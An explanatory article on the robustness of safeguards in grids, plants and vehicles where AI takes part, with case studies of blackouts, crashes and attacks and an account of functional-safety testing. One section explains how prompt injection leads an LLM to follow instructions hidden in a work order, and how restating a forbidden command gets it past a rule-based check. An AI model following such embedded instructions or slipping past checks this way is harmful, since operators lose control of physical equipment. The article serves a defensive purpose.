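# Robustness of AI safeguards in safety-critical control systems

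## What is a safeguard in a control system, and where does AI come in?

Power grids, refineries, waterworks, railways and modern cars run largely under automatic control. Sensors measure what the equipment is doing, a computer works out what it should do next, and valves, motors or switches carry that out. Engineers call the hardware and software that monitor and control physical processes operational technology, or OT, to distinguish it from the information technology used in offices. A mistake in OT can injure people or wreck machinery, so designers add safeguards. A safeguard is any device, rule, check or person meant to prevent a dangerous state or limit its harm, such as a shut-off valve or an operator who responds to alarms.

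Engineers designed most of these safeguards for controllers that follow fixed rules. Artificial intelligence (AI) can change this arrangement by making the decisions that the safeguards check or by working as part of a safeguard. Both uses require attention to robustness, which is how well a safeguard keeps working under faults, unusual conditions and deliberate manipulation. Much of the evidence from 2026 comes from simulations in preprints, which are papers not yet peer reviewed, and little comes from working plants.

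### The control loop

A pipeline fills a tank with petrol, and the tank must not overflow. A gauge, the sensor, measures the level. A controller compares the reading with a target, the set point, and works out how far to open the inlet valve. The valve and its motor are the actuator. They change the flow, which changes the level, and the cycle repeats with a new reading. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes control loops in the same terms, with cycle times that range from milliseconds to minutes. The loop is closed because each result feeds into the next decision. An open loop runs on established settings, and in manual mode a person controls the system.

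The petrol level in the tank rises at a rate equal to inflow minus outflow, divided by the tank's cross-sectional area. If the area is 500 square metres and inflow exceeds outflow by 600 cubic metres an hour, the level rises 1.2 metres an hour, or 2 centimetres a minute. An alarm set 60 centimetres below the rim then gives half an hour's warning.

The controller responds only to the gauge's reading, not to the actual petrol level. If the gauge sticks at a low reading, the controller will hold the valve open until the tank overflows, even if its logic is flawless.

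A programmable logic controller (PLC) is an industrial computer that runs loops like this one on site. A supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system collects readings from many scattered sites, often every few seconds, and sends them commands and new set points. In a grid control room, operators use a SCADA system to watch an electricity network and to open or close its switches.

### Layers of protection

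Designers assume that any single device will eventually fail, so they add others as backup. *Essentials of Safety Instrumented Systems*, an explainer from the equipment maker ABB, lists process design, ordinary control, operator intervention and automatic shutdown as ways to prevent an accident, and relief devices, containment walls and emergency response as ways to limit its harm.

The tank's first layer is ordinary control, in which the gauge, controller and inlet valve keep the level near its set point. On most days this is enough. If the level climbs anyway, an alarm calls an operator, who can close the valve by hand. Unlike a relief valve or an automatic shutdown, this layer depends on a manual action and so on a fallible person, as *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection (IPL)* points out. Teaching slides from Purdue University list the conditions for counting an operator's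 response as protection: an actual alarm rather than just an indication on a screen, someone always on duty where it sounds, procedures and training for the response, and about 20 minutes before the hazard arrives. The tank meets these conditions, with half an hour of warning. If the net inflow doubled, the warning would shrink to 15 minutes and the same operator would no longer count as protection.

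*Control systems*, guidance from the UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), distinguishes interlocks from trips. An interlock blocks a command that might start a hazard. On the tank, it could keep the inlet valve from opening while a switch near the rim detects liquid. A trip responds to a hazard that has already begun. It detects that the process has passed a set point and returns it to a safe state. An interlock releases by itself once the condition clears, but a trip should normally stay in force until someone resets it.

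Process plants handle the more serious trips with a safety instrumented system, a separate set of sensors, logic and actuators that brings the plant to a safe state when the process crosses a limit. The tank would have a second level sensor, its own logic unit and its own shut-off valve. Protective relays play the equivalent role on a power grid, measuring current or voltage at one point and opening a circuit breaker when the values indicate a fault. NIST notes that such devices usually have local programming and can act without an instruction from the control centre.

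The last safeguards are physical devices that contain no logic. A relief valve or rupture disk opens under excess pressure, and a wall around the tank, called a bund or dike, holds what spills. These devices limit the damage even when every sensor reading is false.

Many of these devices are also fail-safe, which means that losing power or signal leaves them in the safe position. For example, a spring may shut the inlet valve when the electricity goes off. This works best where safety only requires stopping something. HSE contrasts passive actions, such as isolating plant or removing power, with active ones such as emergency cooling, which need continued effort and therefore depend heavily on power supplies and other utilities. Some systems have no simple safe state to return to. Cutting power to a district can endanger people who depend on it, and a car in the fast lane of a motorway is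 not safe merely because its controller has switched off. Any plan to "fall back to safe mode" when an AI system misbehaves therefore has to define that mode.

### Why the layers must be independent

The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) glossary entry *Independent Protection Layer (IPL)* defines a layer as independent if it can stop a scenario regardless of what started it or what the other layers do. Independence matters because it affects how much the layers reduce risk together. A worked example in Chemical Processing's *Designing Instrumentation and Control for Process Safety* starts with an accident expected once a year and adds five layers, each of which cuts the risk by a factor of ten. Together they reduce it to once in 100,000 years. If most of those layers are inside one control computer, the total reduction is only a factor of 100, to once in 100 years, however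 modern the computer.

The multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently. Engineers call a single cause that disables several supposedly independent safeguards a common-cause failure. Even if a shared fault disables all five layers in only one case out of a hundred, the combined protection cannot exceed a factor of 100, however reliable each layer is. The shared element can be a power supply, a cable route, a piece of software or a maintenance crew that makes the same error on each device. HSE recommends physical separation and diverse technology, so that a backup does not share the weaknesses of the safeguard it backs up.

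After the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot in England, investigators recommended an automatic overfill prevention system "physically and electrically separate and independent from the tank gauging system", as quoted by UKOPA (2008), the association of British pipeline operators. In the earlier petrol tank example, if the shut-off had taken its reading from the stuck gauge, it would have stayed open along with the valve it was meant to correct.

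According to NIST, safety instrumented systems historically had no connection to the rest of the control system, but some modern ones communicate with it or are built into the same device. This gives operators better information, but it also means that a single fault or intruder can more easily reach both the safety system and the controls.

### Safety, security, and two ways to lose a safeguard

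In December 2025, nine government agencies from seven countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). The agencies included CISA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and ASD's ACSC, the cyber security centre of the Australian Signals Directorate. The guidance distinguishes safety, which concerns physical harm to people, property and the environment, from security, which concerns the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information and of the systems that hold it.

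A security failure can cause a safety failure, but the two call for different reasoning. Safety calculations mostly treat faults as chance events. A second gauge protects well against these because two gauges seldom break at the same time, but an intruder who can falsify one reading may be able to falsify both. NIST likewise says that redundancy in SCADA systems "may not be a sufficient countermeasure in the face of a malicious attack".

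Safeguards also fail in two ways. A bypassed safeguard cannot act at all. AIChE (2019) describes a plant where staff had switched the pressure control to manual, bypassed the high-pressure interlock and disabled the relief valves to keep production moving, so none of the three layers could act. A degraded safeguard still acts, but late, wrongly or less often than it should. If the tank's backup sensor reads 30 centimetres low, the trip will work, but 15 minutes too late. Degradation is often harder to notice because the device is still in service and may pass a superficial test.

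### Four roles for AI

AI can be used in a control system as a forecaster or detector, a controller, an assistant that writes text, or an agent that takes actions. Its role, and sometimes how people use it, determines whether it needs a safeguard or is part of one.

A forecaster or detector is a model trained on past data that outputs a number or a warning. On the tank, it might predict tonight's level from the pumping schedule, or flag a gauge whose readings no longer fit the flow meters. A detector of this kind is part of the guard, and it typically fails by missing the case it was there to catch. False alarms can also do damage by distracting operators and adding to their workload. CISA and ASD's ACSC list this risk alongside the loss of accuracy that occurs when a process drifts away from the training data. Forecasts that feed an operating plan are instead part of the operation being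 guarded. A grid operator who schedules too little reserve power because of a poor forecast needs some other safeguard to catch the shortage.

A learned controller replaces the fixed rule that sets the valve. Developers often produce one by reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions, usually in a simulator, and adjusts itself towards those that earn a higher score. The AI is then the part being guarded, and the trip, the relief valve and any supervising software that can hand control to a simpler fallback are all outside it. *Safety Assurance of AI-Enabled Power Cyber-Physical Systems*, a single-author preprint review by Xie, explains that a model can look accurate in testing and still destabilise a feedback loop if its outputs do not fit the delays and inertia of the equipment. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that when AI acts directly on a process, trouble can escalate before operators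 notice.

The language-model assistant is a large language model (LLM), a system trained on vast amounts of text that answers in ordinary language. It might summarise a burst of alarms or suggest how to respond, and a person then decides. The operator can guard against the assistant's errors only while they have a separate way of judging its advice. HSE counts operators as part of the safety system wherever safety depends on their actions, and requires the hardware and software supporting them to be correspondingly reliable. By that reasoning, an assistant that interprets alarms for the operator is part of the safeguard, even if nobody intended it to be. Because LLMs can fabricate plausible but false answers, CISA and ASD's ACSC advise that they "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions for OT environments".

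An LLM agent can call tools, meaning other programs, so it can take actions as well as write text. Given access to the right tools, an agent could read the tank's level, look up the delivery schedule and command the valve. It needs safeguards more urgently than the assistant does, because its output can reach the equipment without passing through a person. Designers may add a gate, a check outside the AI system that approves or rejects each proposed action. Some also give agents a role in the checking. In *Grid-Agent* (Zhang, Saber and colleagues, 2025), a planning agent proposes switching operations, battery use or cuts in demand, an executing agent tries them on a copy of the network, and a validating agent runs a fresh electrical calculation and either accepts the result or reverses it. Because agents both propose and check the actions, it is fair to ask how independent the checking is.

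### What is in use, and what is still research

The evidence of actual use is strongest for forecasters and detectors. Guidance from CISA and ASD's ACSC describes predictive models as the typical form of AI in the operational levels of a plant, where they are used to detect early signs of equipment trouble and estimate when maintenance is due. It reports that some modern PLCs run small pre-trained models for tasks such as spotting anomalies and maintaining a known safe state. It also says that vendors are building in AI features, such as models that predict grid frequency. BP and several security firms contributed to the guidance, so it draws on some practical experience, but it lists "established and potential" uses together without marking which is which.

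It is harder to establish how widely learned controllers are used. In *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, Lee (2026) writes that factories, electric grids and data centres are moving AI from supporting roles into the control loop, and that early adopters are deploying AI controllers. He runs Dragos, a company that sells security monitoring for OT, so he has a view into many plants but also a commercial reason to stress the speed of adoption. He names no installation. Xie states that reinforcement-learning agents now regulate grid frequency and voltage in real time, but the same review concludes that studies in the field still rely heavily on offline accuracy and limited simulations. It is reasonable to believe that some learned controllers are running, but these sources do not establish how many there are or what they are permitted to do. Operators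 also have reasons not to advertise such details, so the lack of named sites is only weak evidence that the systems are rare.

Language models have so far been used mostly on the office side. According to CISA and ASD's ACSC, they are typically used in business networks, perhaps on data exported from the plant. *Large Language Models integration in Smart Grids* (Madani, Tavasoli and colleagues, 2025) presents 30 "real-world applications", but its entries on running a grid describe what LLMs could do and what an implementation would require. In one entry, an operator asks in plain words for power to go first to a hospital district during a storm, a use that the paper says would need rigorous testing before going live.

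The working systems in the research literature are prototypes. Chehade and Zhu (2026), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid*, trained an assistant for use when a utility shuts off power lines to avoid starting wildfires. It proposes further lines to open so that fewer customers lose supply. Software then checks that the plan is in the permitted format, that the lines are available and that their number is within a budget, before running further electrical checks. If no candidate passes, the system defaults to a safe option such as doing nothing. On a simulated network of 118 nodes, the original model's plans failed the full power-flow calculation in half of the scenarios. Extra training cut that to single digits, but a small conventional neural network did better still on the same measure. Grid-Agent has also run only on standard test networks,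 and Zhang and colleagues describe it as an exploration and explicitly not a production-ready product.

LLM agents in live control are the least documented. Lee says that some companies are "exploring" agents in battery, solar and wind farms and in mining, which could mean anything from holding a workshop to running a pilot. This suggests some movement since the agencies' guidance nine months earlier, but a single opinion article is weak evidence.

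### Two ways to mislead a language model

Language models are open to two forms of manipulation that older control equipment did not face in the same way. One is prompt injection, in which an LLM reads material such as a work order and may follow instructions hidden in it. This can happen because the model receives the operator's request and the documents needed to answer it as one stream of text, and it cannot reliably tell which parts come from someone authorized to give instructions. The assistant could therefore treat a contractor's note about the tank's gauge as a command, even though the contractor has no right to operate anything. CISA and ASD's ACSC name prompt injection among the security risks specific to AI.

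Adversarial reformulation means restating a forbidden request or action in a form that has the same effect but that the safeguard does not recognise. This can mean rephrasing a question the model would otherwise refuse, or giving machinery a different command that leads to the same physical state. Suppose a rule on the tank forbids opening the inlet valve any further once the level is high. Closing the outlet while petrol is still coming in also raises the level, but the rule does not cover the outlet. A check that calculates the resulting level would stop both commands, provided its reading of the current level is correct.

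## What happens when a safeguard fails?

Six cases between 2003 and 2025 are documented publicly in enough detail to show how safeguards fail in practice: the North American blackout of August 2003, the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the Triton intrusion at a petrochemical plant, a pedestrian's death in Tempe, Arizona, the Iberian blackout of April 2025 and the attacks on Polish energy sites that December. Only the death in Tempe is known to have involved AI. Conventional software, fixed rules and human decisions account for the rest, but a learned controller or an AI control-room assistant would depend on the same kinds of sensors, alarms and fallbacks.

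### Alarms that stopped without warning

In 2003 FirstEnergy, a utility in northern Ohio, monitored its network with an energy management system, software that collects readings and sounds an alarm when equipment changes state or a value passes its limit. Operators were meant to act on these alarms to keep a local fault from growing into a large one. According to *August 14th Blackout*, the official final report of the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, the last valid alarm arrived at 14:14 on 14 August. The alarm process had apparently stalled while handling a single event, and new data accumulated until its buffer overflowed.

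When FirstEnergy's alarm function failed, the rest of the system generally went on collecting accurate readings. Operators who knew about the failure could have checked their displays one by one, although this is slow and makes it hard to find the screen that matters. Software of this kind can warn operators when its alarm function fails, but FirstEnergy's lacked this feature. Its operators did not know about the failure and took the lack of alarms to mean that the grid was healthy.

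The backup server did not restore the alarms either. At 14:41 the server hosting the alarm process failed, and its programs moved automatically to a standby machine. The alarm process was still stalled after the move, and the standby failed 13 minutes later. Both failures triggered automatic pages to the IT staff, who did not tell the control room. At 15:08 the staff restarted the main server. Its diagnostics showed every expected process running, so they concluded that the repair had worked. They did not check with the operators, who still had no alarms.

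People outside FirstEnergy had seen parts of the problem. American Electric Power, the utility to the south, phoned at 14:32 about a line that had tripped and reconnected. FirstEnergy had no alarm or log of the event, and its operators trusted their outdated picture of the grid and discounted what outsiders told them. The regional coordinator received alarms about FirstEnergy's circuit breakers, but its staff had to look up which line each breaker belonged to, and they missed the alarms. FirstEnergy's operators and IT staff did not discuss a full restart until after 15:42, when the operators thought the grid was too precarious to give up the computer functions they still had.

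Meanwhile, the company lost three 345-kilovolt lines and one 138-kilovolt line, all because it had not kept trees clear of its wires.

### How the loss of one line spreads

Power divides among all the available paths according to their electrical properties, so an operator cannot simply send it down the line with the most spare capacity. Suppose two identical lines, each rated at 100 megawatts (MW), supply a city that uses 120 MW. Each carries 60 MW. If one trips, the other immediately carries all 120 MW, 20 per cent over its rating. The overloaded wire heats up, lengthens and sags, perhaps into a tree, or its protective relay disconnects it. The 120 MW then shifts to any smaller lines that still reach the city, and these overload even faster. Once no lines are left, the city loses power, even though every relay correctly protected its own line.

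Grid operators guard against this with the N-1 criterion, which requires them to run the system so that even the most severe single failure cannot set off a cascade. In the example, the city could import no more than 100 MW, an amount either line could carry alone. Once a line has failed, that margin is gone. The North American rules of 2003 gave operators 30 minutes to readjust the system for the next failure. In the example, they might start a power station in the city or cut some demand, but only if they knew that the line was out.

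At 16:05:57 FirstEnergy's Sammis-Star line tripped. According to EEPower, its loss closed the 345-kilovolt path from eastern into northern Ohio and put more load on lines in adjacent areas than they could sustain. The investigators' technical report, *August 14, 2003, Blackout*, concludes that after that point the cascade would have been difficult or impossible to stop with the installed protection and controls. Disconnecting some customers around Cleveland and Akron when voltage fell might have relieved the remaining lines, but there was no adequate automatic scheme to do it.

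The August 2003 blackout affected an area with an estimated 50 million people and 61,800 MW of demand, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's interim report, *Causes of the August 14th Blackout in the United States and Canada* (2003). In its final report, the Task Force blamed the practices behind the failures rather than a stalled program or a tree. FirstEnergy had no procedure to keep operators informed about the state of their monitoring tools, no effective test of those tools after a repair, and no backup tool.

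### A voltage rise that load shedding could not stop

The failures in Ohio took almost two hours to build up. In Spain on 28 April 2025, only 24 seconds passed between the first major loss of generation and separation from the neighbouring grids.

Grid operators have to keep both line flows and voltage within limits. They control voltage largely with reactive power, which sustains electric and magnetic fields in the equipment without delivering net energy to customers. Absorbing reactive power lowers the local voltage, and supplying it raises the voltage. A lightly loaded high-voltage line supplies reactive power itself, so voltage tends to rise when less power flows along it.

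Spain relied on generators and on switchable coils called shunt reactors to absorb reactive power, with automatic defence plans as a last resort. None of these worked as needed, according to *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a briefing by ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, on the official investigation. Some conventional generators missed their targets for reactive output. They faced no economic consequence for this, and the rules did not specify how their reactive output should respond to fast changes.

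Renewable plants with a fixed power factor absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. When such a plant reduced its output, it absorbed less reactive power, which pushed the voltage up. Spain had for many years required renewable plants to be capable of voltage control but had not used the capability, as EPRI, a US research institute for the power industry, pointed out (EPRI, 2025). The grid operator had planned to start using it at the end of 2025.

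Operators switched the shunt reactors by hand. They had disconnected some earlier, when oscillations on the grid pulled the voltage down. At 12:32 about 58 per cent of the reactor capacity was connected, and operators had no time to connect the rest. Their measures against the oscillations had worked, but also reduced the load on the lines, which let the voltage rise.

At 12:32:57, generators producing 355 MW disconnected in Granada. Another 727 MW disconnected in Badajoz at 12:33:16, and 928 MW across five provinces a second later. Protective devices disconnect a generator when the voltage is high enough to endanger it, and many of these devices had settings that did not match the rules or the needs of the grid. Spain's upper limit for normal voltage was also unusually close to the voltage at which generators disconnect. Each generator that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power,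 which raised the voltage further for those that remained. By 12:33:21, Spain had lost its alternating-current links to France and Morocco.

Automatic load shedding then disconnected customers in Spain and Portugal as the grid's frequency fell. Load shedding is the right response when frequency falls because of a shortage of generation, but ENTSO-E found that it could not stop a collapse driven by high voltage. Removing demand reduces the load on the lines, which tends to raise voltage. Both countries lost all their load, 25,638 MW in Spain and 5,900 MW in Portugal, according to the trade publication Digital Substation.

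More automation might have helped. Reactors that switched automatically would not have needed an operator's time, and renewable plants that responded to voltage would have absorbed more reactive power as the voltage rose. The panel's main criticism of the defence plan was that it was not designed to handle fast voltage changes.

### One faulty sensor, one disabled brake

A safeguard that responds quickly can still fail if its information is wrong. Boeing equipped the 737 MAX with the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushed the nose down when the wing met the oncoming air at too steep an angle. The aircraft has a sensor for this angle on each side, but MCAS used only one per flight. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee, in its 2019 final report on Lion Air flight 610, found that a replacement sensor read about 21 degrees too high. On 29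 October 2018, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down against the pilots' corrections until the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, another false reading triggered the same software on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed and killed 157 people.

The pilots were the remaining safeguard. Boeing had assumed that they would recognise the unwanted movement and counter it within seconds. But the bad sensor also set off a stall warning and made the speed and altitude displays disagree, so the crews had to interpret several alarms at once. The Lion Air pilots' manual also did not describe MCAS. The Ethiopian crew switched off the electric motor that moved the tail, but could not then correct the tail's position with the hand wheel. Boeing later changed MCAS to compare both sensors and to act only once for each high reading. This was not an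 AI failure, because MCAS followed a fixed rule that was not learned from data.

The Uber vehicle in Tempe already had a working safeguard, Volvo's automatic emergency braking. Uber's modification disabled it whenever the self-driving computer was in control and restored it in manual control. According to Streetsblog USA, Uber said that it could not build its own system on top of Volvo's at the time. This is a real engineering difficulty, since two systems that brake for different reasons can interfere with each other. But disabling Volvo's braking left an attentive person as the only independent protection against an error by the computer.

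On 18 March 2018 the car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road, away from any crosswalk. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the US accident investigators, the NTSB, is quoted by Bus & Motorcoach News as finding that the system first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The system tracked her from then on, but it never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. It reclassified her several times, and its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. It recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, according to Smart Cities Dive.

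At the road's limit of 45 miles an hour, a car travels about 110 metres in 5.6 seconds and about 24 metres in 1.2 seconds. Hard braking on a dry road stops it in around 30 metres. There was therefore ample room to stop when the system first detected the pedestrian, but by the time it recognised the emergency, even instant full braking could only have softened the impact.

The operator in the driver's seat was watching a video on her phone. Uber had cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one less than five months earlier, and the unit running the tests had no formal safety plan, according to Fortune (2019). The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors. A company that makes a person the last safeguard also has to ensure that the person stays alert. Uber later told investigators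 that, by its own estimate, its revised software would have identified the pedestrian and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact.

### Attacks on safeguards

Intruders can also attack safety equipment. In 2017, intruders reached the safety instrumented system that protected a Saudi petrochemical plant against gas releases and explosions, and tried to install software, later named Triton, on its controllers. The software caused a fault, and the controllers shut the plant down, as designed.

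This intrusion has no public accident report comparable to those on the blackouts and crashes, and the account comes mainly from security firms, the equipment maker Schneider Electric and a US indictment unsealed in 2022. The indictment describes two emergency shutdowns and alleges that the intruders meant to stop the safety system from working while it appeared normal. Schneider Electric said that a key switch that could have blocked changes to the controllers was set to allow them. The known harm was lost production. If the intruders' software had worked, staff might not have discovered that the safety system was disabled until they needed it.

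Attacks with physical effects are still rare. The security vendor Waterfall counted 57 worldwide in 2025, as TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes* reports. The attacks on Poland on 29 December 2025 are among the best documented because the national computer emergency team, CERT Polska, published its investigation. According to its *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026), intruders struck more than 30 wind and solar farms and a large plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers.

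At the wind and solar farms, the intruders damaged the controllers that link each site to the grid operator. The sites kept generating power, but the operator could no longer monitor or control them as designed, according to a CISA alert quoted by CyberScoop. In two cases the intruders also disabled protective relays. No generation was lost, but that measure doesn't capture the reduced protection, which would have become apparent only if an electrical fault had followed. At the large heat plant, security software detected and blocked the program meant to destroy the plant's data.

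A Polish minister said that the attacks had come "very close" to causing a blackout for almost 500,000 people. But CERT Polska said that losing the output of all 30 wind and solar farms would not have destabilised the national grid at the time. The minister's figure is close to the number of customers of the large heat plant, where a successful attack could have had different consequences.

In August 2026, CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* disclosed another attack from the same day, on a smaller plant that heats the homes of about 50,000 people. Intruders stopped the controllers of its steam turbine and water treatment and locked the staff out of them. They had come in through a private mobile-data network that operators treated as safe but that let any connected device communicate with any other. Surveys found that this arrangement was common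 in Poland. The intruders had started at a wind farm, and neither its owners nor the heat plant's had any reason to think the two sites were connected.

Staff at the heat plant restored the equipment quickly, and customers did not lose heat. Because contractors were doing maintenance that week, the company first blamed an engineer's mistake and reported the event only for information. CERT Polska took more than three months to work out what had happened. Poland attributed the other attacks to Russia's Federal Security Service in July 2026, but CERT Polska has not attributed this one, according to The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months*.

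### Five recurring causes

The same few causes appear in accidents and attacks that otherwise have little in common.

| Cause | Where it appeared |
|---|---|
| Wrong evidence | Operators in Ohio relied on silent alarms, MCAS on a false angle, and Uber's system on a wrong label for a pedestrian. |
| A rule that did not cover the situation | Spain's defence plan could not stop a fast voltage rise. Uber's design made no provision for people crossing away from a crosswalk. |
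| A disabled guard | Uber switched off Volvo's emergency braking. Intruders disabled relays in Poland and tried to disable the safety system in Saudi Arabia. |
| A common cause | The stalled alarm process moved to FirstEnergy's standby server, and trees took out four of its lines. One bad sensor misled MCAS and confused the pilots. Polish sites shared weak passwords and a network. |
| A person who could not take over in time | This affected operators in Ohio and Spain, the 737 MAX pilots and the operator in Tempe. |

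Most of these failures required more than one of these causes. The false angle reading would have been only a maintenance problem if MCAS had checked it against the other sensor, and FirstEnergy might have coped with the trees if its alarms had worked. This is a reason to be cautious about any safeguard tested only against one fault at a time.

Whether a person could help depended on more than time. FirstEnergy's operators had well over an hour and access to accurate data, but didn't know they needed to check it. Spain's operators knew that the voltage was a problem and had already begun connecting reactors, but ran out of time. Anyone whose plan relies on a person taking over therefore has to show that the person will find out about the problem, have a control that works, and be able to use it before the damage is done.

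Some disabled safeguards are also harder to notice than others. Uber knew that Volvo's braking was off because Uber had chosen to disable it. Staff at the Saudi plant did not know that anyone was tampering with their safety controllers until the plant shut down. Routine checks may catch a switch in the wrong position but miss a device altered to look normal, so the two need different tests.

### Recovery and running by hand

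Restoring power after a grid collapses takes far longer than the collapse itself. Operators restart the grid in sections and have to match generation to demand in each one before joining them. In 2003, parts of the United States waited two days for power, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week. In 2025, Portugal restored power in 12 hours and Spain in 16, which the expert panel considered rapid (The Portugal News, 2026). Some power stations need to be able to start without outside electricity, and the panel recommended testing that ability.

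Recovery can also destroy evidence. At the smaller Polish heat plant, operators reset the locked controllers to factory settings and reloaded the control programs from backups. This shortened the outage but erased the controllers' logs, which even the manufacturer could not recover. CERT Polska found that the staff began at about 7:30, while the intruders remained active in the network until around 10:10. The staff believed they were correcting a contractor's error, so they could not have known that intruders were still present and could have undone the repair. An operator therefore needs backups stored out of an intruder's reach and a way to disconnect the plant from outside networks before using those backups.

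How long people can run a plant by hand depends on how often the process needs attention and how many people it takes to provide it. The Polish wind and solar farms normally run unstaffed and kept generating without remote control, so losing the link was not an emergency for production. In Spain, by contrast, manual switching was too slow for a process that changed within seconds.

The best-known evidence on longer periods comes from Ukraine, where intruders cut power to about 225,000 customers of three distribution companies in December 2015. Crews restored it within hours by working switches at the substations. Two months later, the US government's industrial control security team reported that the companies were still operating under constraints. People can evidently keep a distribution network running for weeks with reduced automation. But these companies had switches that still worked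 by hand and crews who knew the equipment, and a refinery or chemical plant has many more variables to control at once. This case therefore doesn't support a general figure for how many days or weeks people can run a system this way.

AI could make manual operation harder even if it improves ordinary operation. CISA and its Australian counterpart warn in their guidance that heavy reliance on AI may cause staff to lose the manual skills they need in an outage. CyberScoop quotes this warning alongside the observation that many utilities are already losing experienced workers to retirement. The warning is an expert forecast rather than a measured effect. An operator can test it by periodically running the plant without the AI system and recording how long staff can keep the plant within limits.

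### Has an AI safeguard caused a grid or plant accident?

No official finding on the two blackouts, the Saudi plant or the Polish sites attributes the harm to a failed AI safeguard. The closest case is the road crash in Tempe. An AI system was the controller there, and the safeguards that failed to stop its error were a disabled conventional brake and a distracted person.

A handful of well-known cases is not enough to rule out accidents elsewhere involving a failed AI safeguard. AI is also new to control rooms, so there has been little opportunity for such accidents, and an operator may not recognise one when it occurs. The company that ran the smaller Polish heat plant mistook a deliberate attack for a contractor's error. The attack was discovered only because CERT Polska was already investigating similar events and decided to look further. A learned detector that failed to raise an alarm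 could leave even less evidence, unless someone had recorded its inputs and outputs.

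## How do power, process and transport industries test safeguards?

A safeguard may go unneeded for years, and normal operation doesn't show whether it still works. Process plants have the most formal approach to this problem, called functional safety, which starts from the hazard and continues with tests for as long as the plant runs. Grid companies, aircraft makers and vehicle developers rely more on other evidence, such as field records, checks on how engineers wrote the software, and staged traffic situations. Engineers developed most of these methods for equipment with behaviour specified in advance, so the methods suit learned components poorly.

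### From a hazard to a tested trip

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for safety systems that use electrical or electronic parts, including computers. HSE's *Functional safety* calls it the general benchmark of good practice, and treats IEC 61511, which derives from it, as the benchmark for process plants. IEC 61511 covers a safety system from the first hazard study until the plant takes the system out of service.

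The *IEC61508 Guide* separates what a safety function has to do from how likely it must be to do it. On the petrol tank described earlier, the safety function is a trip that closes a separate shut-off valve when the level passes a limit near the rim. The required likelihood depends on how often the tank would overflow without the trip. Suppose the level control fails dangerously once in ten years and the operator misses one alarm in ten. The tank would then overflow about once a century. If the company will tolerate only one overflow in 20,000 years, the trip has to cut the frequency by a factor of 200. It may fail on at most one demand in 200, a probability of 0.005.

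The standards sort such requirements into four safety integrity levels (SILs). The bands below apply to trips that have to act no more than about once a year. The last column gives the number of consecutive successful trials needed to support each level by testing alone, calculated with a rule explained later.

| Level | Average probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction factor | Failure-free trials for 95% confidence |
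|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 | about 30 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 | about 300 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 | about 3,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 | about 30,000 |

The tank's trip needs SIL 2. Outside the nuclear industry, most process trips need SIL 1 or 2 and very few need SIL 3. A result of SIL 4 usually means the company should rethink the process itself.

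Some instruments contribute to safety without reaching SIL 1. Wood points out in *What is Good Practice for the Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems* that there is very little guidance on these. HSE still expects plants to test them periodically for hidden dangerous faults and to control changes to them, including access to their software. A learned detector would probably belong in this group if it gives operators some extra warning but nobody claims that it reduces risk tenfold.

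Engineers next choose sensors, logic units and valves whose failure rates they can estimate, and decide whether to duplicate any of them. Before delivery, the supplier usually runs a factory acceptance test, feeding the logic unit simulated signals and comparing its outputs with the written specification. After installation, the plant validates the whole chain from sensor to valve. HSE's *Discipline guidance* lists reports of these tests among the documents that can support a company's safety case. Independent assessors then check the system before start-up. According to the 61508 Association's *FSA Guidance Document* (2019), they review the validation results against the specification, as well as the arrangements for later tests and changes.

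Once the plant is running, the trip can fail in two ways. HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry* distinguishes safe failures, which may shut the process down unnecessarily, from dangerous ones, which may stop the trip from working when needed. Staff notice an unnecessary shutdown at once, but unless the equipment's own diagnostics find the fault, a shut-off valve that has seized open can go unnoticed until petrol reaches the rim of the tank. Periodic proof tests are meant to find these hidden failures.

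A proof test must exercise the full action that the safeguard has to perform. Moving a shutoff valve slightly shows that it has not seized, but not that it can close completely. A full test may require stopping production, so operators have a continuing incentive to postpone it or do only the partial test.

Engineers repeat the same sequence for any later modification. They assess what the change could affect, test it offline, install it and validate the system again. The Triton intrusion shows why plants also need to control who can change the safety controllers.

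### Calculating the chance of failure

Suppose the whole trip, from sensor to valve, suffers dangerous undetected failures at a rate of one per million hours. Staff test it once a year, or every 8,760 hours, and repair whatever they find. Just after a test, the chance that the trip has failed is close to zero. It rises steadily to 0.000001 × 8,760, or about 0.0088, just before the next test. A demand could come at any time in the year, so the figure that matters is the average, which is half the maximum:

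average probability of failure on demand ≈ failure rate × test interval ÷ 2 ≈ 0.0044

The trip would fail on about one demand in 230, which meets the target of at most one in 200. The tank would overflow about once in 23,000 years.

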